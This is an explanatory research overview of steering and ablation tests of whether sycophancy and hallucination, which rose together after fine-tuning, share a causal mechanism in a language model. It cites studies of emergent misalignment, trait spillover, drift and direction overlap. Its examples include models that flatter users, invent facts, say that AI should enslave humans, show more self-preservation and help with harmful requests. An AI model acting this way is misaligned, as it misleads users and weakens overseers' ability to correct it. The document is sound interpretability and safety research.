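# Steering and ablation tests of whether two co-moving traits share a causal mechanism

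## Two traits that rise together, and what could connect them

In steering and ablation experiments, a researcher adds something to a language model's internal numbers while it runs (steering) or takes something away (ablation), and observes how the output changes. Both methods come from interpretability research, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs. When developers train a finished model further and two of its traits change together, these experiments can help determine whether a single cause inside the model lies behind both changes.

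Suppose a company trains a chat model further on its own customer conversations, and a second language model scores its answers before and after. The average score for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy) rises from 20 to 60 out of 100, and the average for hallucination (stating invented facts) rises from 15 to 45. The company's researchers also find that the internal patterns associated with the two traits overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The training may have changed one thing that raised both traits, but at least four other explanations also fit these results.

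### Directions in the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. The list passes through a few dozen layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to the list, and then a feed-forward step adds its own result. The running total is the residual stream, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes as a shared communication channel. Since each layer adds to the total, anything added at layer 14 remains available to every later layer unless something in between cancels it.

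Activations change with every input, while the weights, which determine what each layer computes, stay fixed as the model runs. Fine-tuning updates the weights through additional training, and its effects can reach far beyond the training data. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

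Many fine-tuning experiments leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a weight matrix W, the adapter learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product gives the change ΔW = (c/r)·BA, where c is a scaling constant and r, the rank, is the number of columns in B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits during fine-tuning. The main direction of change stayed nearly the same when they varied the rank from 4 to 128 and when they trained all the weights. This gives some reason to doubt that traits move together merely because a small adapter has few ways of changing the model.

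A trait direction is a vector in activation space along which text showing a trait differs from text not showing it. Researchers usually compute it as a difference in means, which is the average activation over examples with the trait minus the average over examples without it.

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

Here h is the residual stream at one chosen layer. Some researchers take it at the last token of the prompt, and others average it over the whole response.

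Once v is divided by its length to make it a unit vector, the projection of an activation h onto it, written h·v, measures how far the activation extends along that direction, so it can serve as an internal score for the trait. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The company's 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, which is a lot of overlap in a space of thousands of dimensions, where two random directions would almost certainly have a cosine near 0.

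For character traits, a common version of the recipe is called persona vectors. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), the researcher writes prompts that bring out a trait and contrasting prompts that suppress it, and the model answers both. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only answers that pass on both go into the difference in means. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two models, and sycophancy and hallucination were among the traits that steering raised most. The method failed for "evil" in one of the models, which refused to write examples of the trait and so left nothing to average.

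Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors within the first 0.22% of a model's pretraining, the long initial training on general text, and those vectors still steered the finished chat model. The hypothetical company's two directions may therefore have overlapped long before the fine-tuning that raised both scores, so the company should also measure the cosine between them in the original model.

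### Adding a direction and taking it away

Steering adds a multiple of the trait direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The coefficient α is the steering strength. A positive value pushes towards the trait and a negative one away from it. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For a unit vector v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

For example, in two dimensions, let h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), so that the projection is 3. Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Both leave the component at right angles to v unchanged. Some researchers replace the removed part with a reference value, such as its average over ordinary text, because zero may be an unusual value for the model. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a form of ablation that subtracts the projection at every layer and every token,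 which prevents later layers from restoring the direction.

Steering strengths from different papers are rarely comparable, because residual stream vectors are much longer in some models than in others. Nghiem and colleagues report an 80-fold range in length across the models they studied. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore express steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of the model's residual stream vectors.

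Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, at least at that strength, while removing it tests whether the model was relying on it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports both tests for one response pattern in a Llama model. Adding the direction raised the pattern from 0% to 86% of responses, and ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same length changed nothing. This matched random control is needed to distinguish the effect of a particular direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

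To study two traits, the researcher intervenes on the direction of one, the target trait, and measures both. A change in any non-target trait is an off-target effect.

### Five explanations for the same numbers

Fine-tuning may have changed a shared mechanism, meaning a single internal variable or component that causally drives both traits, so that changing it changes both behaviours. For example, a variable for "give users what they came for" could produce agreement when a user states an opinion and an invented citation when a user asks for a source. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes an explanation of this kind for emergent misalignment. Training on competent but bad advice shifts an internal variable for the kind of author the model is imitating, and the effect is broad because that variable influences answers on every topic. Nadaf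 contrasts this with an explanation in which the breadth is a by-product of optimisation. Training pushes the model in whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also affect other behaviour. Such directions still count as a shared component, though they have no clear meaning.

Alternatively, sycophancy might cause hallucination. For example, a user mentions a treaty that never existed, the model agrees that it was important, and the model then makes up details to fill out its answer. This can happen without training changing anything specific to hallucination. The effect passes through text the model has already written, or through later layers that work on the output of earlier ones. Because the effect runs one way, reducing sycophancy would reduce hallucination, but reducing hallucination would not necessarily reduce sycophancy.

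The overlap could also lie in the measurements. The judge may give long, eager, confident answers high marks on both scales. To reduce this risk, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, scored every reference answer in their 24 trait tests on the scales of all the other traits, and removed or rewrote questions that moved too many scores at once. Directions inside the model can overlap for the same reason. If the sycophantic examples and the hallucinated ones both sound more confident than their counterparts, both difference-in-means vectors will partly represent confidence. In a correlated readout like this, two measurements rise together because they pick up the same signal, though neither behaviour depends on the other's direction.

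A direction can detect a trait well without having much influence on it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six combinations, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), classifiers restricted to the directions with the most downstream influence lost little accuracy (a median of 90.4%, against 93.8% without the restriction) and became much better at steering. The unrestricted classifiers had evidently relied on directions with little causal effect. In both papers the problem mainly affected trained or statistically adjusted detectors, while difference in means steered comparatively well, so the concern is smaller for the company's two vectors but still applies.

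A further possibility is that sycophancy and hallucination have separate mechanisms and the same data trained both. If the customer conversations are full of flattery and also full of unfounded claims, a model that learns to imitate them will pick up each habit, with no internal link between the two. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this idea a mathematical form, taken over from evolutionary biology:

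ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of a trait in the model's outputs, s is the amount of the trait in a particular output, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. A trait rises whenever the outputs that training makes more likely tend to show it, even if nobody wanted the trait. In one experiment, a small model earned reward only for correct answers to arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. The equation holds whether the two traits share a mechanism or have separate ones. It therefore shows that co-movement (two traits rising or falling together after fine-tuning) doesn't require a shared mechanism, but it doesn't rule one out.

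Finally, the rise may have little to do with either trait. Drift is the change in traits that fine-tuning causes regardless of which trait it targets. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets designed to bring out no particular trait, and the trait scores still changed. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect on a smaller scale, in which training data with no preference for any animal still made models more likely to name some animals as favourites and less likely to name others. Damage to the model could also raise both traits. A model that has lost some of its ability to follow a question may both agree too readily and invent too much, which is one reason judges commonly score coherence alongside the trait.

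These explanations can all be true at once. Part of the 30-point rise in hallucination could be drift, part could come from unfounded claims in the data, and the rest could follow from sycophancy.

### What depends on the answer

Suppose the company subtracts the sycophancy direction until the sycophancy score is back at 20. Hallucination might come down as well, or it might stay at 45 and need its own remedy. Even behaviours that share a name may not respond to the same steering. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated two forms of sycophancy, agreement with a user's false claims and flattery of the user, and found that steering either one left the other nearly unchanged. A developer who removed the flattery could therefore still have a model that endorses falsehoods. The researchers also warn that a crude correction for "sycophancy" may suppress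 agreement with users who are right.

The company might also hope to monitor one direction during later training as a warning sign for both traits. For monitoring, unlike correction, the direction only has to rise and fall with hallucination, not cause it. But a correlation found in one dataset may not hold in the next. Condensing several traits into one number can also hide important differences between models. Nghiem and colleagues describe two fine-tuning runs of a Llama model that had moved almost equally far along the main axis of change. One gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%, and it took the full profile of seven traits to distinguish them.

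### Three questions that are easy to merge

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, come close to the company's question of whether two traits share a mechanism in one model. They trained models on documents about fictitious characters with two unrelated habits, such as explaining science like a rubber duck and discouraging human friendships. Fine-tuning on one habit then brought out the other. They also steered with the direction of the first habit to see whether the second would appear. Because the researchers planted this link, it is easier to study than one that arises unplanned in ordinary fine-tuning, but it may be less typical.

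Much of the research on emergent misalignment tests whether one trait uses the same mechanism in several fine-tunes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several versions of the same model, fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. The directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Results like these show how general one trait's direction is across models, but not whether two traits share a mechanism within a model, since two fine-tunes could have the same misalignment direction even if sycophancy and hallucination had separate mechanisms in each.

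*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected the others on a list of 67, in three models. Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a significant effect. The experiments involved no new fine-tuning, so they show how a model responds to steering but not why two traits rose together in training. Because such effects are common, the company could well find one between sycophancy and hallucination even if its fine-tuning had raised the two through entirely separate mechanisms.

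## What fine-tuning experiments show about traits moving together

In a fine-tuning experiment, the researcher changes the training data or method without directly manipulating the model's activations, and a judge scores the model's answers before and after. These experiments can show how often two traits rise together and can rule out some explanations, but researchers must still infer what happens inside the model.

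### Warmth, errors and sycophancy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, report a case close to the hypothetical company's. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. On factual and medical questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Errors and sycophancy both rose, but the 11-point gap partly reflects the general rise in errors. If that rise accounts for 7.4 points, only 3.6 are left to attribute to sycophancy.

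The researchers then tested rival explanations. They rewrote the same conversations in a cold, terse style and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the errors. The warm models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests held steady, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that instructing two models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, also increased errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning.

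Warmth is therefore the likely cause of both increases, but these experiments can't show how it produces them. Either a single internal variable for keeping the user happy or two separate habits learned from human writing would explain the results. The researchers point out that warm language in human writing often goes along with not contradicting people.

Sycophancy and hallucination don't always rise together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets chosen to cause emergent misalignment, and scored eight behaviours, including these two. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to grow, (r' − r)/(1 − r), where r is its rate before fine-tuning and r' its rate afterwards. Averaged over the datasets, hallucination rose by 0.73 and sycophancy by 0.44 in Ministral-3-14B. In Gemma-3-4B,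 hallucination rose by 0.27 and sycophancy by 0.005.

Lost knowledge may explain part of the Gemma result, since that model's scores on capability tests fell by almost six points and any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that forces the two traits to move together in every model, though a particular model could still have such a mechanism.

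### Twenty-four traits and four ways of raising them

The broadest evidence comes from Hunter and colleagues, who raised 24 traits one at a time and measured all the others. Their list includes sycophancy, power-seeking, agreeableness and certainty, but not hallucination. They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before chat training) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. To raise a trait they tried four methods:

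- a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate 50 example answers
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with the judge's score for the trait as the reward

Not every method suited every model, which left 240 runs. The researchers set aside 24 of them because the target trait had barely moved.

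They call the effect on the other traits spillover. For a target trait A and another trait B it is a simple difference:

S(A → B) = z_B(after raising A) − z_B(before)

To calculate the score z_B, the researchers convert each of the judge's marks for B, s, from 0 to 100, into a fraction q = (s + 0.5)/101 and then into a log-odds value, ln(q/(1 − q)). They average these values over the test prompts and divide by their standard deviation, so that traits with different spreads are comparable. The log-odds step stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts for almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90. This matters for traits that a model shows nearly always or nearly never.

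Spillover was common but much smaller than the intended effect. In the median run, the other traits moved 0.27 times as much as the target. Some of the larger side effects were unwelcome. Fine-tuning a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests (+0.84), and fine-tuning it to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

Supervised fine-tuning produced a similar pattern of spillover in all three models. The spillovers in two models predicted those in the third with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order from largest to smallest. This similarity could reflect internal links that the models share, but it could also come from the training data, because all three models learned from the same example answers and an answer written to show one trait carries hints of others. The researchers say that they can't cleanly separate the two influences.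 In a side experiment with an earlier version of their tests, they fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers written by other models. Its traits shifted towards the writer's strongly for one writer (a correlation of 0.90) and clearly for another (0.71), but the match was no better than chance for the third.

### Would one mechanism behave like this?

Agreement was weaker between training methods, with a correlation of only 0.42 between the spillovers from GRPO and those from supervised fine-tuning. Noise probably doesn't fully explain this, because the spillovers from GRPO on one model were more similar to those from GRPO on the others (0.63).

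If two training methods raise sycophancy equally but hallucination unequally, that counts against a fixed shared mechanism. If one internal variable drove both traits, each with a fixed strength, any method that raised sycophancy only through that variable would raise hallucination in the same proportion. At least one of the two methods must therefore also be affecting the traits in some other way.

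These results are compatible with a shared variable. Supervised fine-tuning on 50 answers also teaches their length, tone and vocabulary, while reinforcement learning reinforces whatever the judge scores highly. Both methods could act on the shared variable and add different side effects. The correlation of 0.42 also covers hundreds of pairs of traits, so a few tightly linked pairs could go unnoticed among many loosely linked ones. The result therefore makes it unlikely that fixed links explain most spillover, but it is weak evidence about any one pair.

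Some links between traits survive a change of method, such as those that Hahm and colleagues planted between pairs of habits. Fine-tuning on one habit brought out the second in 23% to 93% of answers. In one of the models, prompting for the first habit was enough to bring out the second in 45% to 56% of answers. Fine-tuning that model on a similar habit instead, such as an interest in chemistry rather than quantum mechanics, brought out the second in at most 10%. Two traits that really belong together should show this selectivity. The company could run a similar test with little effort by prompting its original model to be sycophantic and checking whether hallucination rises, although a positive result wouldn't show how the two are connected.

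Even with these planted links, the first habit could occur without the second. After Hahm and colleagues trained a model not to show the second habit, fine-tuning still produced the first, but the second stayed at 0%.

Hunter and colleagues also found that spillover from supervised fine-tuning was mostly unequal in the two directions. The effect of training trait A on trait B correlated at only 0.18 with the effect of training B on A, compared with 0.56 for GRPO. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged (−0.08). This pattern could arise because one trait causes the other, or because the traits share a variable that only one of the two training sets moved. Asymmetry is therefore weak evidence by itself, and it can also appear under steering.

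The case for shared structure rests mainly on a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. The researchers applied it to 19 of the traits, pooling the runs from all four methods and subtracting each method's average effect. Three clusters emerged, which together account for about half of the variance:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
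- agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness at the opposite end
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics

All three clusters recurred in each model. However, a factor in this sense is a pattern in the scores, and one pattern can have several internal causes.

In an appendix, the researchers looked for the clusters in a model's activations, using 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base from earlier experiments, each fine-tuned on one trait. For each version, they measured how fine-tuning had shifted the average activation at layer 31 on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the traits were behavioural opposites. About half the length of each shift lay along one axis shared by all the fine-tunes. After removing that axis, the researchers found that the shifts for opposite traits were no more opposed than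 those for random pairs, and that only one of the six clusters from the earlier experiments, empathy, appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

These shifts record everything that fine-tuning changed, so they are not difference-in-means trait directions. They still give the company a reason for caution, because two fine-tunes can move a model in similar internal directions simply because both are fine-tunes.

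### Drift

Hunter and colleagues also measured how large drift is. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on three datasets that target no trait, the shifts were about half the size of typical spillover. For instance, the model's care for the user fell by 0.34 units. They estimated a trait's drift in a second way, by averaging the effects on it of every run that targeted some other trait. Predicting each spillover from this average gave a correlation of 0.58, the same as predicting it by prompting the same model to show the target trait. A large part of what looks like a link between two traits is therefore one trait's tendency to move under any fine-tuning.

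In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was back towards the base model. Across the 24 traits, it had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model. Fine-tuning seems to undo some of the effects of chat training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly describes emergent misalignment as erosion of existing alignment, and cites a finding that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened resistance to sycophancy. If chat training had suppressed both sycophancy and hallucination in the company's model, both could return as fine-tuning undid its effects, whether or not chat training had suppressed them by the same mechanism.

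Nghiem and colleagues compared how models' activations shifted after training on dangerous advice about extreme sports and after training on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless training moved activations along the seven trait directions 72% as far as the dangerous training did in their Llama model, and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet across all four models they tested, fewer than 0.5% of answers were misaligned after the harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after the dangerous training. A large internal shift may therefore have very little effect on behaviour.

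Drift also differs from trait to trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* studied preferences for animals and found that those preferences tended to fluctuate most during neutral fine-tuning for the animals a model already named frequently (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings). The paper recommends comparing each trait with how that same trait changes over a neutral run. For the company, that means fine-tuning the original model on the same kind of conversations without the flattery and invented facts. If hallucination rises from 15 to 25 in that run, only 20 points of the original 30-point rise still need a more specific explanation.

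### How selection can raise two traits at once

Even co-movement well beyond drift needs no internal link. The equation of Soubki and colleagues, ΔT = Cov(ω, s), shows why, and its derivation is short. Let E stand for an average over outputs, weighted by their probabilities before a training step, so that the trait's average level is T = E[s]. The step multiplies each probability by ω, and because the new probabilities must also add up to 1, E[ω] = 1. (This assumes that training gives no probability to outputs that had none before.)

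The score of a given output may also change, from s to s + Δs. The new average level is therefore

T' = E[ω(s + Δs)] = E[ωs] + E[ωΔs]

Subtracting the old level E[s] leaves E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]. Since E[ω] = 1, the first two terms are the covariance of ω and s. This gives

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

Biologists know this as the Price equation, after George Price, who published it in 1970 to describe natural selection. The covariance is its selection term. The second term, transmission, accounts for changes in the score of the same output. It is zero when a judge scores text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero when the score is a projection onto a trait direction, because training can change the activations that the same text produces.

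Two traits can rise together with no link between them. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and 20% contain an invented fact, independently, so 4% do both. The training conversations contain each habit in 40% of answers, again independently. A model that learns to imitate them perfectly will flatter the user in 40% of its answers, invent a fact in 40%, and do both in 16%.

| Answer contains | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
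|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.64 | 0.5625 | 0.36 |
| flattery only | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| an invented fact only | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| both | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |

For flattery, E[ωs] is 0.16 × 1.5 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.40. Subtracting the original 0.20 gives a covariance of 0.20, which equals the rise in flattery. The calculation for invented facts is the same. Both traits have doubled in frequency, but flattering answers are still no more or less likely than other answers to contain an invention.

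The company could therefore check whether the flattering answers in its existing data contain more made-up claims than the others. If they do, something connects the traits, though it may only be the topic of the question. If they don't, a shared mechanism is less likely but still possible, because fine-tuning could have moved a shared variable by the same amount on every answer.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a toy policy, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each of the 8,192 entries has its own adjustable number, so two traits cannot share an internal variable. Each answer has a hidden quality that determines its chance of earning a reward. It also has or lacks a trait that never affects the reward but can be more or less common among the good answers. Over 2,000 updates with GRPO, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with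 quality and less common when the correlation was negative, as the equation requires.

Their arithmetic-hint experiment does the same with a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and with sycophancy as the trait. Each hint named one of four possible answers. To measure sycophancy, the researchers took how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint named it, then subtracted how often it chose that same answer when the hint named a different wrong one. A score of 0 means hints have no influence, and 1 means the model always copies them.

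After 100 updates, the score was near zero if the training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or if there had been no hints. The model learned to copy hints only when they were right at least half the time. With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time earns no more reward than guessing, but at 50%, copying beats guessing for a weak model. Sycophancy here was a way of earning the reward, so it was less incidental than the trait in the toy policy. The sum of the covariances matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition.

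In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on mathematical word problems and tracked 15 features of its activations at layer 12, found with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features). They let training change only the layers after the twelfth, so any given text produced the same layer-12 activations throughout. The features that had been associated with correct answers at the start still generally became more active, because the model was writing different text. The company's sycophancy and hallucination projections may likewise rise after fine-tuning even if the part of the model that computes them hasn't changed.

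The equation can account for such changes only after they happen, because computing ω requires the model from both before and after the update.

### General damage

Damage to the model remains a rival explanation. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful fine-tuning damages a language model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct and consistent. They call this persona-model collapse and contrast it with the idea that fine-tuning only switches the model to a nastier character.

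Researchers fine-tuned four large models on code with security holes, and separately on secure code as a control. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. The insecure-code models gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after secure code. Answers also became less consistent, with the inverse of the typical spread between repeated answers falling by 75% on average.

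But stability fell by 60% after the secure code too, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. When answers varied after secure code, they mostly moved by a single point, while after insecure code they more often moved by two or more.

None of the four models showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, and all the versions of GPT-4o answered every item correctly in a simple table-lookup exercise, so the models had not simply become less able. The evidence from inside the model is weaker. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code. The difference from training on secure code was about seven percentage points at the final layer but only half a point averaged over all layers, and the comparison uses one training run of each kind.

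*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for damage, which is overtraining. It compared successive training checkpoints and found that models first learned the task they were being trained on and became misaligned only later, so stopping early avoided the problem. The company can make the same comparison if it has saved checkpoints. Overtraining would be the likely cause if the traits increase only after the model has stopped improving at customer service. An increase from the first steps would suggest that something in the conversations themselves is responsible.

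Standard capability tests can miss damage. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3-8B kept its capability scores, but the share of its answers that the judges found coherent fell by 26.5 points. The researchers scored behaviour only on the coherent answers, which may not be typical of the rest. Fine-tuning on harmless data of the same kind is a better safeguard, and so is the cold training that Ibrahim and colleagues used, because it can reveal damage that no one thought to test for.

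If collapse raised both of the company's traits, it would count as a shared mechanism in the broad sense, because a single faulty component would cause both increases. But the model's answers to the same question should also vary more between attempts, and traits unrelated to pleasing the user should become erratic too.

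## What overlapping directions imply before any experiment

The company's sycophancy and hallucination directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The company can use that number alone to calculate how much steering or ablating one direction will change the internal score for the other trait, but not how the model's answers will change.

### The arithmetic of crosstalk

Call the sycophancy direction a and the hallucination direction b. Both are unit vectors, so a·b = 0.6. After steering along a with strength α, the projection on b is

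(h + αa)·b = h·b + α(a·b)

With α = 5, it rises by 5 × 0.6 = 3, whatever the activation h was before. After ablating a, it is

(h − (h·a)a)·b = h·b − (h·a)(a·b)

If h projects 5 on a and 4 on b, and the cosine between a and b is 0.6, ablating a leaves a projection of 4 − 5 × 0.6 = 1 on b. This removes three quarters of the hallucination score, even though the ablation targeted only a.

This leakage from one score into another is called crosstalk, and it also affects monitoring. If fine-tuning shifts the average activation by 5 units along a and in no other direction, the hallucination score rises by 3. So when the hallucination score rises by about 60% as much as the score along a, its rise adds no evidence beyond the first. A much larger rise would mean that the activations had also moved along the part of b that is perpendicular to a.

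The formulas are exact only at the layer where the researcher intervenes. Later layers process the changed activation, so the projections there can differ.

### Where an overlap of 0.6 can come from

Suppose that both vectors partly represent confidence. Let m be a direction for confidence, p one for sycophancy proper and q one for hallucination proper, all unit vectors at right angles to each other. The company's vectors could then be

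a = 0.775m + 0.632p

b = 0.775m + 0.632q

Their cosine is 0.775² = 0.6, and all of it comes from confidence.

A proof that Belrose published for EleutherAI in 2023 helps explain why difference in means picks up such extras. It allows for labels that are noisy, or that stand for a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. If a linear predictor β·x + c predicts the labels better than a constant guess, then β·δ must be positive, where δ is the difference in means. Otherwise the predictor's average score would be no higher for positive examples than for negative ones, and under the usual loss functions such a predictor can't do better than a constant guess.

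So δ points at least slightly towards every feature that could have predicted the labels. Belrose also proved that δ is worst-case optimal for steering. If the model uses one of these predictors but the researcher doesn't know which, no other direction of the same length has a better guaranteed effect. This is because any other direction has a component at right angles to δ, and some predictor that fits the labels has a large negative weight on that component.

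This helps a developer make steering work, but it makes it harder to learn why steering works. If the prompts that elicit sycophancy also elicit some made-up claims, direction *a* will overlap with the real hallucination feature as well as with confidence.

*Steering Follows Geometry*, a study of emotion directions in a speech model, measured one such extra.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found that steering produced the intended emotion only where that emotion's direction was clearly separate from the others. The researchers built each direction from recordings of ten speakers, then rebuilt it from separate halves of the group. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices. The company can run the same check by extracting *a* from one set of questions and *b* from another.

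Splitting the data also gives a scale for judging a cosine. An anger vector built from half the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with an anger vector built from the other half, and 0.60 with the surprise vector. In that model, a cosine of 0.60 meant that the two emotions were barely distinguishable from the data. Similarly, a cosine of 0.6 between the company's sycophancy and hallucination vectors would indicate clearly different directions if two sycophancy vectors, each built from half the data, had a cosine of 0.95 with each other, but not if theirs was only 0.65.

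A cosine of 0.6 is high compared with other pairs of traits. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.09 between personality directions in a Llama model and 0.08 in a Gemma model, though positive and negative values can cancel in such an average. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its personality vectors as approximately orthogonal, yet reports cosines of 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and −0.71 between calm and careless. It attributes these values, which did not require fine-tuning, to associations in the text the model learned from.

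Fine-tuning can itself add overlap. About half the length of each shift that Hunter and colleagues compared lay along one common axis, which alone would produce a cosine of about 0.25 between two shifts.

### A changed projection is not a changed behaviour

Researchers calculate the projection on b, but the model doesn't have to. Behaviour depends on how the later layers respond. A small push along a changes hallucination by about α(g·a), where g is the gradient, the direction in which hallucination rises fastest. Crosstalk depends on b·a instead, and b and g can point in different directions.

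For example, let b = (1, 0) and a = (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6. If g = (0.8, −0.6), adding b raises hallucination by 0.8 per unit, so b is a working hallucination direction. Adding a raises the projection on b by 0.6 per unit, but its effect on hallucination is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If g = (0.8, 0.6) instead, the cosine between a and b is still 0.6, but adding a raises hallucination by 0.96 per unit, more than b does.

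Steering experiments on related questions have found overlapping directions that had no effect on behaviour, as well as effects from directions that did not overlap. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors extracted from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

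Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, compared a purpose-built sycophancy vector with vectors for three critical roles: a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. Other researchers had extracted the role vectors without any sycophancy data, and their cosines with the sycophancy vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value. Adding the role vectors still reduced sycophancy 68% as much as subtracting the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

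In Gemma the cosines were zero or slightly positive, so from overlap alone we would have expected a little more sycophancy, not less. The Qwen result is weaker evidence because random vectors at the same strength produced about 40% of the roles' effect on average.

Some side effects of steering arise in the generated text, so comparing directions cannot reveal them. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered three models along directions for acknowledging feelings, interpreting them and asking questions, which are three elements of an empathetic reply. The directions for questions and acknowledgement were nearly at right angles, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.13. Adding the question direction still reduced acknowledgement in every model, by as much as 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 2 in Llama. The researchers suggest that the questions took the place of acknowledgement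 in the reply.

In the same Llama model, the question direction was much more strongly related to the interpretation direction (cosine −0.45), but adding the question direction lowered interpretation by only 0.06. The cosine predicted the sign of such effects fairly well, but not their size.

The cosine between two trait directions can't correctly predict even the sign of every steering effect. Because a·b = b·a, it predicts that steering sycophancy affects hallucination the same way that steering hallucination affects sycophancy. Ong and colleagues found many pairs of behaviours in which the two effects had opposite signs.

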